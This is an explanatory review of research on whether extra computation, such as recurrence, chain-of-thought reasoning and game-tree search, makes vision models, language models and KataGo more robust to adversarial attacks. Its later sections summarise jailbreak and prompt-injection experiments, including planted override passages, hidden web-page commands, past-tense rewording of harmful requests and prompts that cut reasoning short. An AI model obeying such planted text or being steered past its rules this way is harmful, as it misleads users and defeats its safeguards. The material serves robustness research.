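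A further experiment used a mask, a meaningless pattern shown immediately after each picture. A mask is thought to disrupt feedback while leaving the first sweep of processing intact. With the mask, performance was clearly worse on the challenge images than on the control images when the picture appeared for between 34 and 167 milliseconds. The difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds.

AlexNet's internal activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the monkeys' early responses, but less than 20% in the late responses. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better, and so did a small recurrent network. The deeper networks also solved more of the challenge images. This supports the idea that extra layers can substitute for recurrence. The gain didn't come from a higher parameter count, since AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and ResNet50,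 one of the deeper networks, has 26 million.

Kar and colleagues inferred feedback from timing without switching it off directly, so a slower forward route could explain part of the delay. There is little doubt that feedback exists, however. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) reports recordings of electrical activity in 31 people and brain scans of 27. Recurrent activity affected the early visual cortex first and then a region that responds to objects, where the activity shifted from representing features of medium complexity to representing more complex ones.

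The challenge images are closer to a test of robustness than Spoerer and colleagues' photographs, since many contained clutter or partly hidden objects. But the researchers chose them because AlexNet, an old network, did badly on them. The results show that monkeys can handle images that are hard for AlexNet, but not how monkeys would do on images chosen to be hard for monkeys.

### Harder mazes and longer curves

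Recurrence has a clearer advantage on problems that can be made larger. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, trained recurrent networks on two visual puzzles and tested them on harder versions. The first task was to mark the route through a maze. The training mazes were 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 grids, and the harder test mazes were 19 × 19 and 25 × 25. A maze counted as solved only if every pixel was right. In the second puzzle, two dots lay at the ends of dashed curves among shorter distracting ones, and the task was to determine whether the same curve joined both dots. The training curves had 9, 14 or 18 dashes, and the harder test curves had 21 or 24.

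A network with 3 × 3 convolutional filters needs more steps for larger puzzles of this kind, because each filter combines a pixel only with its immediate neighbours, so information moves one pixel per step. The 9 × 9 mazes are 24 pixels wide and the 25 × 25 mazes are 56, so information about a dead end takes about 23 steps to cross the small maze in a straight line and 55 to cross the large one. Thirty layers of such filters would be enough to cross the small maze but not the large one. A feedforward network can get round this by shrinking the image or using larger filters, but these choices must still be made before the length of the route is known.

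In earlier networks of this kind, a person had to set how many steps to run on a harder problem. Veerabadran and colleagues added a small component that produces a score at each step, and the network stops when the scores add up to almost 1. If the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35, it stops after the third step, when the total reaches 1.05. It then bases its answer on an average of its activity at the three steps, weighted by the scores. The training objective includes a term that favours stopping early, so that the network doesn't run many steps on an easy maze.

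The networks learned to stop sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. They generalized to harder problems of unfamiliar sizes without retraining, running for many more steps than they had in training. This is robustness to one kind of distribution shift, in which the rule stays the same and the problem gets longer. It is also the strongest case for recurrence in vision, because the useful number of steps has no upper limit, whereas there probably is one for tasks like telling a dog from a cat.

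### Hidden and cluttered objects

The most direct test of whether loops help with damaged pictures came out much less favourably. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) altered pictures of eight kinds of object, including cats, buses and bananas, in 16 ways. They covered or deleted parts of each object, put clutter behind it or scrambled some of its spatial detail. They chose these alterations because earlier studies had linked them to recurrent processing, and their own experiment confirmed the link as far as masking can. In 218 people who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, a mask lowered accuracy on the harder alterations but had no significant effect on the easier ones.

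They then tested 15 networks with between 4.5 and 110 million parameters. Nine had recurrent connections within layers, from later layers to earlier ones, or both, and ran for five steps. Six were feedforward, including two built to match recurrent networks in size. Recurrent networks did better than the small feedforward networks they were derived from, but little better than feedforward networks of similar size. Once the analysis accounted for parameter count, recurrence made no significant difference to accuracy. Larger networks were more accurate, especially on the hard alterations, and the alterations that were hard for them were more similar to those that were hard for people.

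This result favours size over recurrence, but less strongly than it seems to. The estimated difference between the two kinds of network was 1.3 points, close to the 1.7 points that Spoerer and colleagues found between their recurrent network and the deeper network they compared it with. With only 15 networks, a real difference of that size could easily be mistaken for chance. Much of the size effect may also come from one network, the feedforward VGG16, which was the largest and about 10% more accurate than the others. The experiment does rule out, at least for these designs, a large benefit from a few loops on the kind of picture where people seem to use them.

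The four experiments on extra processing measured different things:

| Study | Pictures | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoerer and colleagues | Ordinary photographs | Accuracy and response time | Recurrence helped at equal parameters, but not at equal computation |
| Kar and colleagues | Images on which AlexNet did badly | Accuracy and timing in monkeys | Recognition took 30 milliseconds longer |
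| Veerabadran and colleagues | Larger mazes and longer curves than in training | Robustness to harder problems | More steps helped |
| Maniquet and colleagues | Hidden, cluttered and scrambled objects | Robustness to damaged pictures | No significant benefit at equal size |

None of these studies measured how well a recurrent network resists adversarial attacks. There is no obvious reason to expect recurrence alone to give much protection, because an attacker can unroll the network and compute a gradient through every step, as in training. If the network sets its own number of steps, the attacker can also target the stopping rule and may be able to make the network stop before it has corrected itself.

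### Adversarial examples for people

The argument from the brain also assumes that brains resist adversarial examples. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They couldn't calculate a gradient for a person, so they relied on the tendency of images that fool several different networks to fool others too. They altered each picture to fool ten image classifiers at once. They also put a layer in front of each classifier that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail people can't see.

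Thirty-eight people then sorted the pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs, by pressing a button. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten masks of random black and white dots. The short exposure caused people to make some mistakes even on ordinary pictures, which made small effects easier to detect. It also limited the time for feedback, so that the brain would work more like a feedforward network.

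Making the pictures harder to see could also lower accuracy, so the researchers included two controls. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it kept its strength and texture but no longer lined up with the image. In the other, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the classifiers, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration only added noise, it would not affect which wrong answer they chose.

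The attack influenced people's answers, which shows that some of the patterns that fool networks carry information that human vision also uses.

The experiment appeals to supporters of the single-pass claim because the same alterations misled people at a glance but not on a longer look. The researchers had limited the alterations so that a person with unlimited time would still give the original answer. But a longer look also gives the eye more light and lets it move around the picture, so a person who does better after two seconds than after 70 milliseconds may have gained from more information, more feedback or both.

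The alterations were also very large. Each colour value could change by 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. For a standard picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, this allows a straight-line distance of √150,528 × 32/255, or 48.7. Guo, Lee and colleagues make this comparison in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022). They add that a distance above 20 is enough to fool people without any model, by pasting in part of another object. The experiment therefore shows that patterns designed for machines can mislead people, but not that people are as easily misled as machines. Human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures was estimated at about 90%, so people are not immune either.

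### Adversarial examples for neurons

Guo and colleagues looked for much smaller attacks that would change the responses of neurons instead of decisions. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a monkey, the same region that Kar and colleagues had studied. They needed a gradient to find the image change that would most alter a site's response, so they adjusted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to predict the monkey's responses and attacked that model. They showed the resulting images to the monkey, used the new recordings to improve the model, and repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of their smallest attacks grew 2.7 times.

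A site's sensitivity is the largest change an attack caused in its response, divided by the response's normal variation across ordinary pictures. If a site's response usually varies by 20 spikes a second and an attack shifts it by 10, its sensitivity is 0.5. The same measure works for a network's units, whose outputs have no natural scale.

Units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true gap between the adversarially trained networks and the neurons is probably larger, because the researchers used exact gradients to attack the networks but only approximate ones to attack the monkey's neurons.

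The attacks needed very little change to the picture. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73 (√3, because three colour values each change by 1). Attacks of size 1 had a measurable effect, and people trying to tell the altered images from the originals were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One site responded weakly to dogs, but an alteration of size 2.5 to a picture of a dog made it respond as strongly as it did to its preferred kinds of picture. The average size needed to do this across sites was 4.0. Attacks of size 10 made sites fire at about 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their preferred kinds of picture.

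A monkey's visual cortex is recurrent and has vastly more connections than ResNet50 has parameters, yet its individual neurons were no more robust than the units of a single-pass network trained against attacks. Neither size nor feedback had made them so. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, which includes the time when Kar and colleagues saw late answers emerge. (A correction that arrived near the end of that window would be partly hidden in the total.)

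The sensitivity of single neurons doesn't imply that a monkey's decisions are equally easy to disrupt. Guo and colleagues suggest that later areas, or the population of neurons as a whole, may correct errors in single cells. Suppose a decision depends on a thousand neurons, each most sensitive to a different image change. A small change can strongly alter the responses of a few neurons but will barely affect most of the others, so the decision may stay the same. Guo and colleagues also raise the possibility that monkeys' decisions are less robust than people assume. Testing this would require a similar attack on the animal's behaviour, refined over many sessions.

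Copying the brain may still help in other ways. Dapello, Marques and colleagues reported in 2020 that putting a simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, in front of convolutional networks made them more robust to altered images. Such results need careful checking, because Hoak and colleagues had trouble running AutoAttack on models of this kind. If the benefit is real, it doesn't depend on loops, because each image passes through the simulation only once.

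### How many steps the cortex takes

Some people reverse the single-pass argument and say that the cortex is the shallower system. Kar and colleagues cite an estimate that signals take about 10 to 15 milliseconds to get from one stage of the visual pathway to the next. They also note that a primate can identify an object in a single fixation of the eyes, which lasts about 200 milliseconds. That leaves time for at most 13 to 20 successive stages, and fewer after subtracting the delay before signals reach the cortex. The extra 30 milliseconds for a challenge image allows two or three more stages. By comparison, ResNet-152, one of the designs that Elsayed and colleagues attacked, has 152 layers.

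A stage of cortex may do more computation than a network layer, since each area contains several layers of cells and a single neuron may combine its inputs in a more complicated way than a network unit does. One rough estimate equates an area with about 14 network layers, so a sweep through ten areas would equal about 140. By the same count, GPT-3 performs 192 steps for each token, two in each of its 96 layers. These figures rest on guesses about what neurons compute and could be wrong by a large factor, but they put the cortex in the same range as deep networks, far below the thousands of steps it would need for depth alone to explain why people are harder to fool.

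A shortage of processing steps is unlikely to explain why modern classifiers are fragile. A 152-layer network probably has as many steps as the cortex takes in a single glance, but it is still easy to fool after ordinary training. Adversarial training made ResNet50's units about ten times less sensitive without changing its 50 layers.

Over longer periods the brain has an advantage. In three seconds a person can make about 15 fixations, enough time for some 200 to 300 successive stages at the rate Kar and colleagues cite, and can choose where to look next based on what the last fixation revealed. A classifier that receives one fixed picture can do neither. It is unclear how much of human robustness depends on this. In the masking experiment, the monkeys' disadvantage on challenge images disappeared once they had 267 milliseconds, so a single long glance was enough for those pictures. But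 the experiment did not use pictures designed to fool monkeys, which might well take longer to recognize correctly.

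## Longer reasoning in language models

Extra steps did little to make recurrent image networks more robust when size was held equal, but most of those networks ran for only a few steps. A language model can write thousands of words before it answers, running the network again for each one. In several experiments, longer reasoning made attacks on the same model fail more often. It helped much less when the attack exploited an unclear rule or corrupted an image before the reasoning began.

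### One pass per word

Most current language models are transformers, which process each token in its own column, from the bottom layer to the top. At every layer, a mechanism called attention lets a column collect information from the columns of earlier tokens. Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down. A result from the fortieth layer can reach the first only through the tokens the model writes, which become input to later passes.

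A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, so a longer answer involves more passes. Kimi K3 has only its 93 layers to work out a one-word answer, but if it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, a result can pass through as many as 93,000 layers. Each token carries little information from the last layer back to the first, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000.

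### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a long series of swaps, such as "swap the second and fourth cups". To find where the ball ends up, a person tracks its place, updating it after each swap. This procedure is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states (here, the five places) and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol (here, each swap).

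A transformer that answers immediately must process the whole series in a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve by combining simple votes, if the circuits grow only moderately as the input gets longer. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some finite-state machines, including the one for five cups (there is a shortcut for four or fewer), though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed size can track the ball through series of every length in one pass.

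Written steps remove this obstacle. The model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so that each pass has only one swap to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
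| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Run any finite-state machine |
| Proportional to n² | About 1,000,000 | Tell whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

The proof of these gains shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find out what the current cell contains, the transformer must look back to the machine's last visit to that cell. Matching the two visits is difficult because attention produces averages more easily than sums. If the machine is at cell 3, its position appears as 3/10 at the tenth step but as 3/20 at the twentieth. The transformer therefore also keeps 1 divided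 by the step number, which gives the pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so a rescaling operation of the kind transformers already use makes them identical.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes an idealized form of attention, a small change to the usual rescaling, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text.

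The limit on a single pass may also have little effect at practical lengths. Two swaps in a row are equivalent to one rearrangement of the cups, so a network could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. If each round needed four layers, Kimi K3's 93 layers would have room for 23 rounds, enough for about 8 million swaps. If a model that deep fails after fifty swaps, it probably never learned this method in training. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps, but their theory and a failure of training would explain that result equally well.

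The theorems concern whether a model can get the right answer on unaltered inputs of any length, so the limit on computation they establish isn't necessarily a limit on robustness. Altering a picture of a cat to fool a network disrupts steps the network already performs, and doesn't in itself mean the network needs more of them. More steps don't automatically help either, because the attacker's text remains part of the input on every pass. A limit on computation does limit robustness when a change makes the problem longer, as with the larger mazes that recurrent vision networks solved by running for more steps.

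### The same model with more time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how extra reasoning affects attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning with the same method that improves these models' ordinary performance. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks and, except in the image tests, no special prompt to help them resist the attacks. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so any improvement came from the extra computation.

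In the simplest tasks, a model had to add or multiply two numbers or solve a harder mathematics problem. The prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could write anything there, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

One attack filled the passage with examples that all gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack more successful, but with any number of them, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one case, a model read 22 examples that gave the answer 42 and considered giving the same answer. It then noted that the examples were inside the passage it had to ignore, and correctly worked out that 66 × 53 = 3,498. This looks like the error correction that a single pass lacks.

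Longer reasoning also helped against several other attacks:

- A second language model wrote the passage and revised it after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.
- Web pages contained hidden commands telling the model to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, these failed almost every time in most settings.
- Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels between were all about the same, at roughly 16.
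- An attack with full access to the model used gradients to choose the internal vectors that represent the passage. More reasoning helped on nearly every task, but an attacker who could choose enough vectors still often succeeded.

These results are good evidence that extra steps can improve robustness without extra parameters. Zaremba and colleagues contrast them with earlier work in which models trained with more compute were, if anything, easier to manipulate into breaking their rules. But the experiments did not hold total computation equal, so a fuller test of the single-pass claim would compare a model that reasons at length with a larger model that uses the same computation to give a short answer.

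### Unclear rules and altered pictures

When an attacking model could rephrase a harmful request freely, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long its target reasoned. It often removed the obvious bad intent and asked for general information that would also serve the original purpose. A related test used harmful requests rewritten in the past tense, such as asking how people used to plagiarize instead of how to plagiarize. With many examples in the prompt, these attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original requests.

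Zaremba and colleagues blame the rules rather than a lack of robustness, because the rules don't clearly forbid many of the resulting answers. This is plausible, since giving a model more time to apply a rule helps little if the rule doesn't settle the case. But the explanation does little to help a company that wants to withhold the information.

Images were another weakness. The researchers tested a version of o1 that can read images, using 200 photographs that others had altered to fool Google's Bard. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. Because the images were not designed for o1, an attack built for it would probably have done better.

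### Smaller open models

The gain does not require a very large model. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when a model stopped too early and making it give its final answer when it reached the limit.

When the limit on its reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, ignored about 75% of the instructions planted in a document, up from about 35%. It also kept a secret in its prompt from an attacker about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused about 70% at every length. Some of the improvement may only be recovery from the 100-token limit, which cuts off a model that normally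 reasons for much longer. Longer reasoning also made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning.

### Reasoning from a corrupted picture

The poor results on images led McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, to propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). It holds that reasoning protects a model by helping it follow a rule, such as "ignore small distortions", but only if the model can still make sense of the altered input. The hypothesis therefore predicts that extra computation will help more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarially trained models should gain the most, because their training data already includes attacked images.

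In one example, three image-reading models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then chose a label from each description without seeing the picture. A model without adversarial training described an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird that might be a duck. Claude labeled this "redshank", another bird, after a little reasoning and correctly chose "American coot" after more. Longer reasoning helped only when the description still mentioned a bird.

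Models of this type usually run a picture through a vision network once, and the language model then reasons about the result. Even when the reasoning is long, the model doesn't use it to guide what the vision network looks for in a second pass, whereas feedback in the brain may guide vision in this way.

To test the hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues used three versions of a model called LLaVA, with no adversarial training, a little, and a lot. They attacked pictures to make each version misstate an object's colour, shape or texture, for example by calling a football a cube. The prompt could include a sentence describing the object correctly, along with an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. The researchers repeated the sentence up to five times as a crude way of adding computation. They then counted the gradient steps that an attack needed to succeed:

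| Adversarial training | Attack limit 16/255, no sentence to five copies | Attack limit 64/255, no sentence to five copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 to 7.0 | 6.2 to 7.4 |
| A little | 18.8 to 27.2 | 6.7 to 9.2 |
| A lot | No success within 100 steps | 25.4 to 63.2 |

Under the stronger attack, the five copies of the sentence in the prompt made the most robust version two and a half times as hard to fool but helped the others much less. The version with a little adversarial training gained more when the attack was weaker, as the hypothesis predicts. But this doesn't really test reasoning, because the copies add computation without adding sequential passes, and they also give the model the correct answer.

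A second experiment used written reasoning on the 200 pictures altered to fool Bard. The accuracies without and with reasoning were:

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no adversarial training | 69.5% to 82.0% | 38.0% to 44.5% |
| LLaVA, a little | 61.5% to 71.0% | 56.0% to 65.5% |
| LLaVA, a lot | 62.0% to 72.5% | 62.0% to 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% to 68.5% | 27.0% to 27.5% |
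| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% to 67.5% | 13.0% to 18.0% |

On altered pictures, reasoning led to statistically significant gains only for the two adversarially trained models. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because the ordinary LLaVA gained 13 pictures out of 200 and the lightly adversarially trained one gained 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two large models are better evidence about size. Without reasoning, they kept only 43% and 23% of their original accuracy on the altered pictures, while the much smaller ordinary LLaVA kept 55%. The large models' test was harder, with 1,000 possible labels instead of 30, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, their size did not make them robust or enable reasoning to make up the difference.

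The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. Forcing it to reason for thousands of tokens per picture significantly improved its robustness only after the researchers had adversarially trained its vision network. This is the clearest support for the hypothesis, because the language model doing the reasoning didn't change. However, some versions of the vision network made the model fairly robust with almost no reasoning, and more reasoning then helped little. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit. If so, the benefit of reasoning doesn't always grow with initial robustness, and may shrink once a model is robust enough.

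### Recovering from a wrong step

A mistake in a model's written reasoning can affect every later pass, and longer reasoning can correct it only if the model notices it. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested this by giving 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems, either correct or with a planted fault, and asking them to finish. They used 100 problems for each kind of fault.

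In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons and gets 42 more, but the planted step says that this makes 54, not 56. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini accepted the 54 and got the final answer wrong. In another problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a similar mistake, called it a typo and corrected it. For models with published sizes, these were the accuracies:

| Model | Parameters | After correct steps | After an arithmetic error |
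|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 98% | 92% |

The smallest model lost 58 points, while the models above 100 billion parameters lost between 3 and 8. Nearly all the improvement came below 100 billion parameters. The two largest models did slightly worse than the next two, though with only 100 problems the difference could be chance. The four largest models are all mixtures of experts that use only 17 to 41 billion parameters per token, so the size above which more parameters add little may be lower than their total sizes suggest.

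Size mattered much less for other faults. For each kind of fault, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line relating a model's parameter count to the share of its accuracy that it kept. A tenfold increase in parameters raised that share by about 19 percentage points for arithmetic errors and 6.5 for changed units, such as seconds in place of minutes. It added about 3 points for missing steps and for false claims attributed to the problem's author, and less than 1 for irrelevant remarks. Even small models coped well with irrelevant remarks, so larger models had little room to improve. The results for units are harder to interpret because some questions didn't say which unit the answer should use.

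These slopes are rough because the fit includes guessed sizes for five closed models, up to 2 trillion parameters. The models also differed in their training, and the study did not separate this from size. The solutions were only 3 to 10 steps long, and some planted errors were glaring, such as 9 × 4 = 15. A model's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible and harder to catch. Even so, the results suggest that size and extra steps can work together, because if a small model accepts a wrong sum, further steps that rely on it do not help, and such errors accumulate over long tasks.

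### When longer reasoning does harm

More reasoning helped o1 on average but not in every instance. Zaremba and colleagues compared attempts at the same reasoning setting in which the model happened to reason for different lengths. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of attempts than in those of median length. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. A confusing attack could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer, so the long reasoning may not have caused the failures. But in some cases the attacking model had found ways to distract its target into using a lot of computation on something irrelevant.

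A little extra reasoning can also make a model less robust, because it improves the model's ability to follow instructions, including the attacker's. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't do the extra multiplication. With somewhat more reasoning it could, and the attack succeeded more often. The success rate fell towards zero only at higher levels.

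Attackers can also try to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which left it more vulnerable. The larger o1-preview was much less affected. A developer could detect this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning. Recurrent vision networks that choose when to stop have the same weakness.

### Repeating layers instead of writing words

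A language model can also take extra steps without writing extra tokens, by running some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Researchers call this design a looped transformer. If a model has 24 layers and runs the middle 8 five times, each token passes through 8 + 40 + 8 = 56 layers, but the model stores parameters for only 24.

A loop can carry far more information from one step to the next than a written token can. An internal representation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 65,000 bits, compared with 17 for a token. For some problems a loop also needs far fewer steps. If each repeat of a block could merge swaps in pairs, ten repeats could handle a thousand swaps, whereas writing down the ball's position after each swap takes a thousand tokens. This shortcut works because two swaps can be merged without knowing where the ball is. Many long calculations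 have no known shortcut of this kind, and for those a loop would need about as many repeats as a chain of thought needs steps.

Like a recurrent vision network, a looped model with a fixed number of repeats can be unrolled into a network of fixed depth, so the theoretical limits on fixed depth still apply. These limits don't apply in the same way if the number of repeats can grow with the length of the input.

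If McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis extends to looped models, repeating the loop will help against attacks only when the layers before it can still interpret the altered input. Because the steps are internal, an attacker would at least have no written reasoning to read, but neither would the developer.

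## The record of Go programs and AI agents

Go programs used extra computation per answer long before language models did. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of the early 2020s, uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, then runs the network again on many possible continuations before choosing a move. It is far stronger than any human, yet it has lost most of its games against some opponents that amateurs can beat.

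### KataGo's size and the attacks on it

The network that researchers first attacked has about 47 million parameters, not the ten million guessed by the forum commenter who thought attackers had beaten only small networks. It has 40 blocks, each 256 channels wide. If a block contains the usual two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, and 80 layers have about 47 million. A later version with 60 blocks and 320 channels has about 111 million. Kimi K3 is about 60,000 times the size of the 40-block network.

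In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They trained it only on its own moves, so the training did not reward imitating KataGo's style or playing well in general. They started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

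The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

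The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of its own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. A human player can avoid this by capturing the small group first.

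The adversary has only 6 blocks of 96 channels, or about a million parameters. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, describes a network of the same dimensions that reached the level of a strong amateur through ordinary training. The adversary, which was trained only to exploit KataGo, loses to amateurs but beats a superhuman program with 47 times as many parameters.

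A human Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose.

### More search per move

KataGo measures search in visits, which are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. It is superhuman at 64 visits. More search made the ring attack less successful, but only slowly:

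| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million takes about 2,400 times as much computation and cuts the adversary's odds of winning by a factor of about 14. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. Search is a kind of loop, so this is some evidence that extra steps help a network of fixed size. But each step relies on the same network to judge positions. If the network misjudges nearly every position with a ring in it, examining more positions corrects the mistake only when the search reaches the capture.

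### Retraining and a change of architecture

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could barely win a game against the retrained network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. One was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method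 that fails on large rings.

These are the win rates of the adversaries that the two teams trained to beat each network by a ring attack:

| Network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022, 40 blocks | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| Retrained, May 2023, 60 blocks | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Retrained, December 2023, 18 larger blocks | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
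| Retrained, May 2024, 18 larger blocks | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, 40 blocks | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer, 16 layers | | 78% at 65,536 |

After each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against more than 95% of the time. A new adversary, trained without seeing the intermediate rounds and with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended network, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make some attacks harder. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original network won 66% of games against the defended one.

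The researchers also found an attack that did not use a ring. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The transformer result is good evidence that convolution is not the cause. The network trained only on its own games, yet it lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never faced it. But the transformer was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

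A network that mixes the two designs has done better, though on a less demanding test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer blocks, and reports that the average probability of losing to the ring adversary dropped from 70% to 24%. Tseng and colleagues describe an early version of this network as similar in size to the convolutional network it was compared with, so the gain came from the design. But the test used an existing attack, and every defence in the table also worked better against old attacks than new ones.

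The KataGo project moved to transformers in the summer of 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. In its announcements, the project describes gains in strength and efficiency but does not mention ring attacks.

### Small networks or a separate skill

None of these experiments enlarged a network while holding its training fixed, so KataGo's record doesn't prove that scale fails to bring robustness, although it is often cited as proof. Of the three retrained versions, the 60-block network had received the least training against rings, yet it lost the smallest share of games in the table. Its size may have helped, but it also faced an earlier attack. The adversaries that beat the other two versions were made by further training the one used against the 60-block network, so the comparison can't show whether size helped.

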